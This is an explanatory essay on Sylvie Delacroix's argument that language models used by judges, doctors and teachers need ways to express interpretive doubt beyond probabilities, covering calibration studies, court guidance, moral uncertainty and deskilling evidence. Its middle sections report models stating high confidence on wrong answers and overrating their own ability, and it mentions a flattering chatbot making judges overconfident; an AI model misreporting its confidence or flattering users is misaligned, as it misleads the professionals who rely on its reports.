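# Sylvie Delacroix on how language models should express uncertainty in courts and the professions

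## Delacroix's work, and how language models express doubt

Sylvie Delacroix is a legal philosopher at King's College London who studies how judges, doctors and teachers come to see what matters in the case in front of them. Since 2024 she has also written about how large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that generate text by predicting it one fragment at a time) may affect that ability. Her topic is uncertainty communication, which means the ways a system shows its user how far, and in what respect, its output is open to doubt.

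Engineers who work on how language models express doubt mostly try to get a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Delacroix thinks this work is worth doing but leaves out doubt about how to interpret a situation. For example, a doctor may have every test result and still be unsure whether to write "possible domestic abuse" in a patient's notes. A percentage would be an odd thing to offer that doctor.

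Delacroix became the first Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law at King's College London on 1 March 2024, and she directs the college's Centre for Data Futures. Before she turned to language models, much of her work was about habit. In *Habitual Ethics?* (2022) she examined how much of ethical life happens without deliberation. Her later writing on judges relies on the related idea of moral perception, which is the trained ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, often before one can say why. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, lists Delacroix among the legal philosophers who give moral perception this much weight and calls their approach a minority view, so lawyers who read her papers may well not share her starting point.

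In a 2022 article on professional responsibility in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, Delacroix criticised how courts define what professionals owe to lay people. Courts start from the gap in knowledge between doctor and patient, or lawyer and client. According to King's College London's page *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, she argues that this focus misses a different vulnerability, which concerns the continuing ability of a patient, client or pupil to rebuild a sense of self. If she is right, a tool that only supplies better information can address only part of what makes people vulnerable to professionals.

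Delacroix also worked on machine learning before she turned to language models. She called for "ensemble contestability features", a forerunner of the interfaces she now proposes, in her writing on interpretability (how far people can understand why a system produced an output). She and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence developed data trusts, in which a group pools its legal rights over personal data and a trustee bargains on the group's behalf. The first pilots began in 2022. Lawrence also co-wrote one of her papers on language models. In all of those papers, Delacroix prefers letting groups decide to leaving each user to adjust their own settings.

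### The three papers

All three main papers came out in 2025, though two had circulated for a year or more on SSRN, where legal scholars and social scientists post drafts.

Delacroix (2025), in "Designing with Uncertainty" (*Minds and Machines*, 35:41), proposes language-model interfaces as "transitional conversational spaces", places between private intuition and public debate where people can try out half-formed thoughts. She offers this as one design direction and does not want every system built that way. The draft (SSRN 4751774) was originally titled "Lost in Conversation? Hermeneutics, uncertainty and large language models", according to the reference list of *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), which dates it 21 April 2024.

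"Moral Perception and Uncertainty Expression in LLM-Augmented Judicial Practice" followed in the same volume as article 44. In it, Delacroix applies the argument to judges and warns of harm to judicial practice as a whole that no single decision would reveal. The draft is SSRN 4787044, and its title also seems to have changed. In *Examining epistemological challenges of large language models in law*, Paseri and Durante (2025) cite a 26-page SSRN paper by Delacroix from 2024 called "Augmenting judicial practices with LLMs", with a subtitle about rethinking how the models communicate uncertainty, given the systemic risks. Their citation has no SSRN number, so the match is based on author, year and subject, but it would be surprising if these were two different papers. The published title no longer mentions systemic risk and begins with moral perception.

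In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the doubt that matters in medicine, education and law cannot sensibly be expressed as a percentage. They propose participatory refinement, a process in which a professional community repeatedly decides together how a system should express doubt. The paper has fourteen co-authors, most of them computer scientists, and appeared in *RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, a journal of the Royal Statistical Society, after a preprint in September 2025.

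### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B shows fairly directly how strongly the model favours B. Confidence is harder to read from free text, because one legal conclusion can be worded in hundreds of ways, each with a tiny probability, even when every likely wording means the same thing. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of commercial models often cannot see the token probabilities, and cites evidence that training on human feedback, a standard step in making a chatbot, distorts them.

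Another method, which needs no access to the inside of the model, is to ask it the same question, say, twenty times, with some randomness left on, and count how many answers agree. Eighteen matching answers would suggest high confidence. This takes twenty times as much computation as asking once, and it fails where the model has learned a common mistake, because the model will repeat that mistake consistently. At least one judge has done something similar in a published opinion. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, and compared the small variations in their replies to the variety of ordinary speech.

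The simplest method is to ask the model, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" This works on any chatbot, and most of the recent measurements use it. But the answer is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, or simple compliance with the request for a number.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A model that answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer is calibrated if 70 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 50 are right.

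Researchers often score this with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example, the model with 70 right answers out of 100 scores (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21, and the model with 50 right scores 0.29. The second model would have scored 0.25 on the same answers if it had stated 50% throughout. The Brier score rewards honesty because, on average, a model scores best when it states the true probability.

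A model can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless to the person reading its answers. If it gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which 30 to check. To help with that, its confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and a model can have either this property or calibration without the other.

### What the 2026 measurements found

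ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. A model that guessed at random and honestly said 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the fifteen did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, came last at 0.367. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 (one volunteer is not much of a baseline, but it does suggest that the best models were not hopeless at this).

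A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models tended to default to 25% confidence on these but were right more often than that, so overconfidence is not universal, even within one test. These questions still had definite answers, which anyone standing on that street corner that day would have known. The benchmark paper also mentions MAQA, a separate dataset of questions with several valid answers, where methods for estimating uncertainty can perform worse. Those questions are closer to the cases Delacroix has in mind.

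Calibration was much worse in a test on mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average stated chance of success on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by saying 50% every time.

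The ranking was more reliable than the probabilities themselves. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but would be badly misled by taking them literally.

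The gap would probably be a different size for a judge's or a doctor's questions. The model was forecasting research it had not yet done, which is harder than judging an answer already written. It also chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, which favours problems it had overrated.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines the confidence that models state in answers they have already given. It covers models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the part of the test with buried evidence, the models gave 167 wrong answers, of which 120 (72%) came with a stated confidence above 80 and only 15 with a figure below 50. The models also routinely gave figures between 90 and 100 and were right far less often than that. The error counts alone would not show overconfidence, because a model that said 95% to everything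 and was right 95% of the time would also be confident in all its errors. This overconfidence matters for a professional who checks only the answers marked as doubtful, because they would miss most of the errors.

Training can apparently reduce this kind of overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after a model was trained for calibration, most of its errors were low-confidence ones, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. The paper's analysis suggests that the model already had an internal signal of its uncertainty and that training helped it put that signal into words. If this holds more widely, such overconfidence is an engineering problem with a plausible fix.

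Delacroix and colleagues accept that calibration techniques have improved, but argue that a mismatch between probabilities and professional judgment would remain even if the calibration problem were solved. Every method above estimates the chance that a given answer is correct, which requires a correct answer to compare it with.

### Language models in court

Judges already use these systems, mostly for routine work. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* draws on interviews, limited in scope, in which judges described using them to summarise long transcripts, organise legal research and get a technical concept explained before turning to the usual databases. It also mentions more sophisticated practices. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales have Microsoft Copilot on their own computer platform. The foundation warns that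 deployment is "materially outpacing" independent evidence about the effects on the people the courts serve, and that informal use by judges, lawyers and people without lawyers happens outside any pilot or design process.

Courts' use of AI differs a good deal between countries. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026) compare Brazil, China and the United States, and attribute much of AI's effect in court to governance, data infrastructure and local conditions. China has gone furthest in building AI into the trial itself. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system that assists judges from case filing through to drafting documents. China's Supreme People's Court had already stated in an opinion of December 2022 that AI may not decide a case in the judge's place and that its results are for reference only.

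Quebec's Superior Court issued a notice in October 2023 about what lawyers and litigants submit to the judge. It urges caution with legal authorities or analysis taken from a language model, tells people to rely on authoritative sources such as official court websites, and asks for human control over anything a machine has generated. The guidance for judges in England and Wales allows them to use AI for tasks such as summaries but advises against using chatbots for legal analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for what is issued in their name, and they must not enter confidential material into a public chatbot.

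These rules settle who is responsible for the output and which tasks are off limits, but they let the tool's maker decide how it should express doubt. That decision may matter most in hard cases. Nielsen and Swoopes, two researchers at Harvard, warn that a judge's uncertainty in such cases may increase reliance on the tool just when the tool is more likely to fail.

One small test comes close to that situation. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, took eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text at issue was ambiguous. Its answer differed from the court's half the time. With so few cases and a model that is years out of date, we can infer little about current systems from that result. The test's design is more interesting, because Scher had to treat the court's reading as the right answer to score the model, even though competent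 judges disagree about whether a text is ambiguous.

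## Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about interpretation

Professionals are unsure both about facts and about questions that may have more than one defensible answer. Delacroix and her co-authors give these two kinds of doubt separate names.

Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more information or better methods could in principle remove. A doctor who doesn't know whether an infection is bacterial can order a test, and until the result arrives, it is useful to know that the infection is 70% likely to be bacterial. Hermeneutic uncertainty is the kind that remains because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. Delacroix connects it to what the philosopher John Rawls called the burdens of judgment, which can lead reasonable people to interpret the same information differently and reach different conclusions. Ethical uncertainty is the part of hermeneutic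 uncertainty that arises because human values are unfinished and still changing. For instance, medical opinion on how much a doctor should tell a patient's family has changed and will probably change again.

A rough way to tell epistemic from hermeneutic uncertainty is to ask whether people who had all the facts could still reasonably disagree. If they could, the uncertainty is hermeneutic. The disagreement has to be reasonable because people with the same facts may also disagree when one of them is wrong. Delacroix and colleagues offer no test for separating a legitimate reading from a mistaken one, and it is hard to see what a neutral test would look like.

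### When a probability doesn't suit the question

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year, but nobody can estimate the chance that an entirely new kind of business will succeed. Delacroix and colleagues think that professional doubt often belongs to a third category, hermeneutic uncertainty, in which the question is whether a probability suits the judgment at all, even if someone can calculate one.

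Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who keeps coming back to the doctor with vague complaints that change from visit to visit. Diagnostic software can attach a probability to each medical condition that might explain them. But the doctor suspects domestic abuse, and so also has to decide how to read the symptoms, given that psychological trauma can affect how a patient presents physically; what to write in the notes, when the patient's safety is at stake as well as their health; and whether to ask directly, given that disclosing abuse carries risks for the patient. Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the software might flag that the pattern "warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and might also propose giving the patient more time to talk.

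Much of the uncertainty in this case is about facts. Whether someone is abusing the patient is a fact, even if it is hard to establish, and a doctor would sensibly act differently if the probability were 2% than if it were 60%. The danger of writing something down also depends partly on facts, such as whether the abuser can see the patient's records. Software that sometimes displays a prompt about family dynamics needs a rule for when to display it, and that rule may well use a number that the doctor never sees.

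But even if the doctor knew that the chance of abuse was exactly 30%, they would still have to decide what they owe to a patient who has not raised the subject, and whether safety justifies recording something the patient may want to keep private. Doctors who agree on the 30% can disagree about these questions, and better data on abuse would not necessarily settle their disagreement.

### One courtroom question, three doubts

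The same mixture occurs in court. The following example is invented, not taken from Delacroix's papers. A woman asks for a protective order against her partner, and the judge has to decide whether his messages amount to coercive control (a pattern of monitoring, isolating or intimidating a partner). He sent about forty a day, asking where she was and who was with her, and often asked for a photograph as proof. He never threatened her. The judge consults a language model, which classifies the messages as coercive control, cites a precedent, and gives a confidence of 85%.

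The 85% might be about whether the cited precedent exists, which is a simple kind of epistemic uncertainty. The judge can look the case up, and a well-calibrated probability would help them decide which citations to check first.

The figure might instead describe how courts have ruled on similar facts. Say the model found 20 cases of persistent messaging, and the courts found coercive control in 14 of them, or 70%. This uncertainty is also mostly epistemic, since a more thorough search would give a better count. But someone has to decide which cases are similar. If 8 of the 20 involved explicit threats, and the courts found coercive control in all 8, then they found it in only 6 of the other 12. Leaving out the cases with threats lowers the figure from 70% to 50%, and whether to leave them out is a question of interpretation.

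Or the 85% might be about whether this conduct should count as coercive control. A judge who has read every message, heard both partners and has no doubt about what happened could still read the messages as clumsy anxiety or as surveillance. That doubt is hermeneutic, and partly ethical, because ideas about how much partners may ask to know about each other are still changing. Many couples, for example, now share their phone locations all day. The judge can't resolve this doubt with the 70% from earlier cases, because that figure only reflects how other judges interpreted other people's messages.

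A judge who sees a single figure can't tell which of these doubts it measures. Someone could agree with this and want separate figures for the precedent and the case count without accepting the rest of Delacroix's view.

### The argument against quantifying everything

Delacroix and colleagues' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Professionals face hermeneutic as well as epistemic uncertainty, and dealing well with both is part of their expertise.
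2. A probability can express epistemic uncertainty but misrepresents hermeneutic uncertainty.
3. The way a tool expresses doubt affects what its users pay attention to. A probability directs them to a particular variable, while an open question about interpretation makes them look more widely.
4. Professionals who stop paying attention to questions of interpretation gradually lose the ability to notice them.
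5. So tools that express all doubt as probabilities will weaken professional expertise, and they need other ways to express hermeneutic uncertainty.

The co-authors give the 70% chance of a bacterial infection as an example of a good use of a number, so this is not an objection to numbers in general.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since it requires only that some cases of each kind exist. Premise 2 is a philosophical claim, and there is a serious body of work against it. Premises 3 and 4 are psychological claims, which Delacroix and colleagues support with reasoning and examples but not measurements.

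### Putting probabilities on interpretations

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a way of deciding what to do when one doesn't know which moral theory is correct. One assigns each theory a probability, works out how good each option would be if that theory were true, and chooses the option with the highest average, weighted by those probabilities. They recommend this method when the theories provide enough information to calculate that average.

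Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, has explored the same idea for judges. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) uses the term "normative uncertainty" for not knowing what one ought to do. A judge can know all the relevant facts and still be uncertain in this way. This uncertainty differs from disagreement because a judge sitting alone can have it.

Take the messages again. On reading A they are not coercive control, and on reading B they are. The judge is 60% confident in A and 40% in B. Wrongly applying A would leave a woman without protection, at a cost of 10. Wrongly applying B would put a needless order on her partner, at a cost of 2. The expected costs are:

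- applying A: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- applying B: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

So the judge should apply B, even though A is more likely to be right. Applying A would be the better choice only if the judge were more than 83% confident that A is right.

*The Uncertain Judge* (Cox, 2023) shows why following whichever view seems most plausible can go wrong. A judge might be 45% confident in a legal theory that favours the defendant, and 30% and 25% confident in two others that favour the claimant. If the judge followed the most plausible theory, they would rule for the defendant while thinking that ruling 55% likely to be wrong.

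This shows that people can put numbers on doubts about interpretation and that the numbers can improve a decision. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that such doubts can't be quantified at all. Delacroix and colleagues have a stronger case with their third category, where they object that a probability leaves out what matters, because the expected-cost method does leave out several things.

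One is a common scale for the costs. The 10 is how bad it would be to apply A if B were correct, and the 2 is how bad it would be to apply B if A were correct. These numbers may not be in the same units. If the 10 were worth only 2.5 in A's units, the expected cost would be 1 for applying A and 1.2 for applying B, so the judge should apply A. For MacAskill and colleagues, the right method depends on whether the theories only rank the options, also measure how far apart they are, or do so on a shared scale. If the readings only rank the options, the judge can treat them somewhat like voters, and a vote weighted by the judge's confidence goes to A by 60 to 40. With the same confidence in each reading, the judge therefore gets opposite answers depending on whether the costs are comparable.

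The probabilities are rough as well. Cox's 2023 article reworks *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in public schools. An imaginary judge called Diomedes is 70% confident in originalism (interpreting the constitution as its drafters understood it), which in Cox's simplified version favours upholding segregation. He is 20% and 10% confident in two other theories, which favour striking it down. With Cox's illustrative scores, striking it down wins by 4.7 to 4.6. But Cox grants in a footnote that we can only estimate such confidence as a range, and gives a range of 55% to 85% for Diomedes's confidence in originalism. If the other two theories keep their relative shares, striking down segregation wins by 5.55 to 3.9 at the bottom of that range and loses by 3.85 to 5.3 at the top, so a judge in that position would learn very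 little from the calculation.

Cox acknowledges these problems. She offers the method as a starting point without defending it, and she wrote in 2026 that nobody has solved normative uncertainty.

The judge also needs a list of readings before the calculation can start. Perhaps the demands for photographs matter because the woman stopped seeing friends who didn't want to be in them. A judge who hasn't noticed this possibility can't assign it a probability. Noticing it takes moral perception, and premise 4 is a worry about losing that perception.

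A deeper disagreement is over what the 60% measures. In Cox's model, the judge is trying to do what a judge ought to do but is unsure which theory correctly describes that, so 60% is the probability that A is right. If both readings are legitimate, as they are in Delacroix's definition of hermeneutic uncertainty, the 60% looks more like how strongly the judge leans towards A. It is then unclear what "wrongly applying A" means, and the expected-cost calculation depends on it. Someone who thinks hard cases have right answers will find this method much more natural than someone who doesn't.

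### What the calculation does to the conversation

Delacroix and colleagues object to *Moral Uncertainty* on different grounds. They accept that its methods are principled for an individual making a decision, but say the methods favour convergence over dialogue and may close off the conversations through which a profession works out how to handle doubt.

This seems overstated as a criticism of the method itself. The judge in the example faces an expected loss of 1.2, which would fall to zero if they could find out for certain which reading was right. Further thought and discussion are therefore worth up to 1.2 to that judge, and MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to moral information. But this figure covers only the value of discussion for the decision at hand, not what other judges might gain from hearing the doubt.

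Cox's own work strengthens the objection. She imagines a judge split evenly between two legal theories that each treat the case as obvious but favour opposite sides. It is rational for this judge to flip a coin, but irrational to admit it in the written opinion, because a ruling that rests on a coin flip would be obviously wrong under both theories. Cox argues that the same often holds for judges who weigh probabilities and stakes, and concludes in *Super-Dicta* (2025) that a conscientious, rational judge who is uncertain will often decide for reasons that differ from those in the opinion. The method can help a judge decide, but it doesn't make the judge's doubt public. In the example of the messages, later judges would read a confident case for B and never learn that its author thought A more likely.

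Cox and Delacroix are closer on what to do about machines. Cox thinks it is a mistake to build a single legal theory into an automated judge when people are unsure which theory is right, and suggests that language models might help judges by pointing out where their principles conflict. She also worries that a flattering chatbot would make judges overconfident. In *Inescapable Uncertainty and the Judicial Role*, a review of Cox's work, Jiménez (2022) suggests that institutions and cultural practices may be part of the answer. But the practices he has in mind narrow the range of theories available to judges, while Delacroix wants professions to keep some of their uncertainty open.

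### Could one simply count the disagreement?

A defender of numbers has another reply that doesn't require assigning probabilities to legal theories. If reasonable judges would read the messages differently, one could ask a hundred of them and report the split. "Seventy out of a hundred judges would call this coercive control" is a good statistic, and a model could try to predict it.

Getting the figure involves choices, such as which judges to ask and how much of the couple's history to include. Pruss and Allen make a similar point in *Against AI Jurisprudence* about judges who use language models as evidence of what legal words ordinarily mean. They argue that the method appears objective, but someone still has to use discretion to get from the output to a meaning. The figure can still be useful, since every survey involves choices and careful researchers explain theirs.

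A better reply draws on what Delacroix and colleagues write about group-level statistics, such as how often courts have ruled a certain way in a class of cases. They accept that such figures can be technically robust, but argue that a professional has to judge the particular case, with its own history and circumstances. A survey could answer the epistemic question of how a hundred judges would vote. But each judge would still have to decide whether these messages should count as coercive control, and could not do that by looking up the survey's result. The thirty in the minority would not be wrong merely because they were outnumbered.

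The reply shows that the count can't replace the judgment, but it gives no reason to hide the count. If 95 judges out of 100 would find coercive control, a judge inclined to disagree has good reason to look again. If the judges would split evenly, a confident judge has reason to think the question is more open than it seemed. A tool could usefully show either figure, as long as its users don't mistake the size of the majority for the probability that the majority is right.

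## Why Delacroix sees a risk to judicial practice as a whole

In her paper on judges, Delacroix rejects the view that courts exist to assess and contain uncertainty. If that view were right, a language model that could reliably quantify its own uncertainty would be a "formidable support tool". In the abstract, listed on PhilPeople (an online index of philosophers' work), she calls this understanding of uncertainty narrow.

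The paper's earlier title referred to systemic risks, meaning harm to a practice as a whole that can't be seen in any single decision. Delacroix's reasons for expecting such harm are spread across several works, and this section brings them together.

Delacroix starts from normative change, meaning change in the standards by which a profession or a legal system judges conduct. Such change often begins when someone senses that a rule is wrong before they can explain why. In "Designing with Uncertainty", she quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that people need to "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". She adds in her forthcoming article "Structural Uncertainty and the Conditions of Transformative Agency" that people can lose the ability to see that an existing framework has become inadequate.

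This capacity, moral perception, depends on habit. In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix argues that habits and intuitions can make the difference between competent professionals and brilliant ones, but can also blind them to a client's vulnerability. In the slides for her talk *Ensemble Contestability*, she describes the aim of her wider project as preventing "habit rigidification". On her account, habits stay flexible through exercise, especially conversation with people who see the same situation differently. In her 2025 Dartmouth College lecture *The Architecture of Moral Attention*, she presented research that treats conversation as a "moral experimentation window", a chance to try out a view before committing to it.

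Language models matter here, Delacroix argues, because people treat them as conversational partners, and any conversational partner gradually affects what one notices. Fluent replies lead users to interpret a model as charitably as they would a person, though she doesn't claim that models have intelligence or intentions. Since so many people use these systems, she expects the effect to reach whole practices. In the worst case, habits of perception harden and moral understanding turns from "dynamic practice to static ideology".

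"Designing with Uncertainty" is mainly about democratic debate, and its claims about conversation may apply less strongly to judges. Judges spend their careers listening to advocates who are paid to influence what they notice, so they may be harder to influence than most people. But judges know which side an advocate is on, and their experience may help them less with a chatbot, which has no obvious side.

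### A harm that an appeal wouldn't catch

The best-known problem with language models in law is invented citations. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* describes an arbitration award that the Superior Court of Quebec annulled because the precedents it cited did not exist. The court also held that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision to a language model. This failure is serious, but anyone who looks up the citations can find it, and a court can then annul the award.

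Delacroix worries about decisions that would pass this check. Suppose that over ten years, judges who use a model become slightly less likely to notice when an established rule treats someone badly. Each of their judgments cites real cases and applies them correctly. An appeal court would find nothing wrong with any of these judgments, especially if its own judges used the same model.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, public health or fundamental rights, among other things. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The risk Delacroix describes depends on how judges use a model, so a small model could pose it too.

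The Act separately classes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as "high-risk" and says that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". Van Grunsven doubts that this is enough, because people who supervise a machine tend to defer to it. She borrows the term "false humanization" from the law professor Andrea Roth for the mistaken belief that any human involvement makes an automated process safe. Delacroix's worry would apply even to a judge who never deferred to the model but gradually stopped asking certain questions.

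### The marital rape exemption

A real change in the law can help to test the argument. The following test is not taken from Delacroix's papers.

For centuries under English law, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The usual authority was the judge Matthew Hale, who wrote in a treatise published in 1736 that a wife gave her consent when she married and could not take it back. Twentieth-century judges made exceptions. In *R v Clarke* (1949), the judge held that a court's separation order had revoked the wife's consent. But in *R v Miller* (1954), where the wife had left and petitioned for divorce but did not yet have a court order, the judge held that the husband was still exempt from a charge of rape, although he could be guilty of assault.

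In *R v R* (1991), the wife had moved to her parents' house. Her husband forced his way in and tried to rape her. No court order was in place, so the facts were close to those of *Miller*. The trial judge nevertheless ruled that the husband could be guilty, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously upheld the conviction. It held that marriage had become a partnership of equals and that the exemption was no longer part of English law.

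Suppose the trial judge had consulted a language model that was well calibrated to earlier authority. It would probably have given a probability of perhaps 90% that the exemption applied. This would have been a reasonable estimate. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in one in ten of the answers it gave at 90%, and *R v R* would be one of those.

A further problem arises if judges act on the estimates. Suppose lawyers challenge 100 settled rules, and the model gives each a 95% chance of surviving. Without the model's influence, 95 would survive and 5 would fall. If judges trust the model and strike down only one, four rules they would otherwise have abolished stay in force. Yet the model's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, so an auditor would probably conclude that it had improved. Checking individual answers would miss this harm, which can occur without any obvious mistakes by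 the model.

The history only partly fits Delacroix's account of normative change. Judges who kept finding exceptions to Hale's rule without rejecting it may well have sensed that something was wrong before they were ready to say so. But by 1991 many others had said so clearly. Campaigners had attacked the exemption for years, Scotland's highest criminal court had rejected it in 1989, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had provisionally recommended abolishing it in 1990. A model that took all this into account would have been much less confident that the exemption would survive, and might even have encouraged a hesitant judge to reject it. The danger is greatest early on, when a rule's critics have not yet written much that a model could learn from.

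Delacroix's worry applies even to a model that makes no errors, because a correct answer about the authorities can still lead a judge to stop there. Asked about the authorities as they stood in early 1990, such a model would have answered correctly that they supported the exemption, with some exceptions. The judge would still have had to decide whether the law should go on treating marriage as permanent consent, and no account of the authorities could settle that.

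But a good textbook would have given the same answer, and textbooks didn't prevent *R v R*. Delacroix's argument therefore works only if conversation with a model affects a judge's attention more than reading does, or replaces conversations with colleagues that would have kept the question open. Someone could also think that Parliament should have abolished the exemption, because when judges change the criminal law, the change applies to a defendant who has already acted. On that view, a tool that made judges more cautious would do less harm.

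### Does moral perception fade without practice?

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

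The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain some of the drop. The centres also did many more colonoscopies overall in the second period, and busier doctors may miss more. Still, the result is suggestive for Delacroix because the doctors presumably still knew what an adenoma looks like but seem to have become less able to notice one.

It is hard to draw conclusions about judges from adenoma detection. A pathologist can check whether an adenoma is present, but nobody has a similar count of the morally important details that a judge missed. Detecting adenomas is also one narrow task that the AI helped with directly, whereas judges also use moral perception outside work, which may help them maintain it.

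There is some evidence from courtrooms that expressing doubt can help people think together. *Navigating uncertainty and negotiating trust in judicial deliberations* describes a professional judge, called Valdemar in the study, who decided an assault case with three lay judges. The evidence about the attack was good, but the defendant had an intellectual disability, and Valdemar was unsure how to evaluate intent. He explained exactly what he was unsure of and compared the case to a well-known one, which allowed an open discussion. Another judge's doubt led to distrust. The study attributes the difference to how clearly the judges defined their uncertainty and whether the lay judges shared it. So expressing uncertainty can support the kind of conversation Delacroix values, but may undermine that conversation if the uncertainty is vague.

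### How much do chatbots influence people?

Delacroix's claim that people respond to models as conversational partners is plausible. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. Their accuracy was better than chance but below 75%. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) note that people increasingly ask these systems for moral advice, and that the models judge a dilemma as the user presents it and can't investigate what the user left out. A colleague who had heard the same witness could ask a judge about something missing from the judge's account.

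The claim that models gradually change their users is harder to support. In "Designing with Uncertainty", Delacroix argues for it on the grounds that conversation works both ways, but reports no measurements.

Her claim would also be hard to test, because it concerns what people notice more than what they believe. Someone's view on taxes could stay the same while they became less likely to ask who a tax would hurt. A survey of people's opinions before and after they used a chatbot would not detect this change. Researchers might have to follow judges for years to observe the effect Delacroix describes.

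A model could also influence a judge more directly. A judge who asks a model how to interpret a statute may change their mind about what it means. The judge would know that the conversation had taken place and could discuss it with colleagues, so this influence would be easier to detect than the slow kind Delacroix describes.

Judges seem open to some uses of AI and wary of others. In focus groups with 12 UK judges, described in Village Magazine, participants saw a role for AI in legal research, summaries and "boring" administrative work. One thought a "cheap and cheerful" tool might be fine for a £500 dispute over a used car. Participants also suggested that AI could analyse the background and precedents for a sentence and recommend one. This suggestion matters most for Delacroix's argument, because sentencing requires a judge to work out what is important about a particular person. The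 focus groups are evidence of what some judges think, but not of how their habits change.

### From individual judges to the whole practice

Even if models weakened each judge's moral perception, judicial practice as a whole might be affected less than individual judges. Suppose 100 judges hear cases involving an unjust rule, and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing the problem. The chance that at least one notices is over 99%. If a language model halved each judge's chance to 2.5%, the chance that at least one notices would still be 92%. One judge who notices can start a line of argument that others take up, as the trial judge in *R v R* helped to do.

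This calculation assumes the judges are independent of each other. If all 100 use the same model, and its summaries routinely leave out the detail that would have alerted them, they may all miss it. Delacroix's argument is therefore much stronger for a court system that buys one tool for everybody than for one whose judges use a mixture of tools or none. A single judge who does notice the detail may also achieve little if colleagues and appeal judges can't see why it matters.

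*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports a series of experiments that measured a different harm to law as a whole. The more AI contributed to law made by judges or legislators, the less moral authority people gave that law. This loss of public respect could occur even if judges' perception did not decline, so the experiments support the general idea that AI can damage a practice, but not Delacroix's explanation of how.

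### What if judges' perception is biased?

One might welcome a decline in judges' reliance on moral perception, since what judges perceive depends on their prejudices. In *All judges on the couch?*, Van Domselaar defends a view of judging based on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who held that seeing other people justly takes continual effort. Van Domselaar concedes that this view may not be critical enough to keep racism and sexism out of what judges see.

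Van Grunsven cites the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. In the ten years after it came into effect, employers won 92% of the court cases. Van Grunsven takes this as a sign that judges' discretion can undo moral progress that legislators have written into law. The figure doesn't prove bias by itself, because many of the claims may have been weak.

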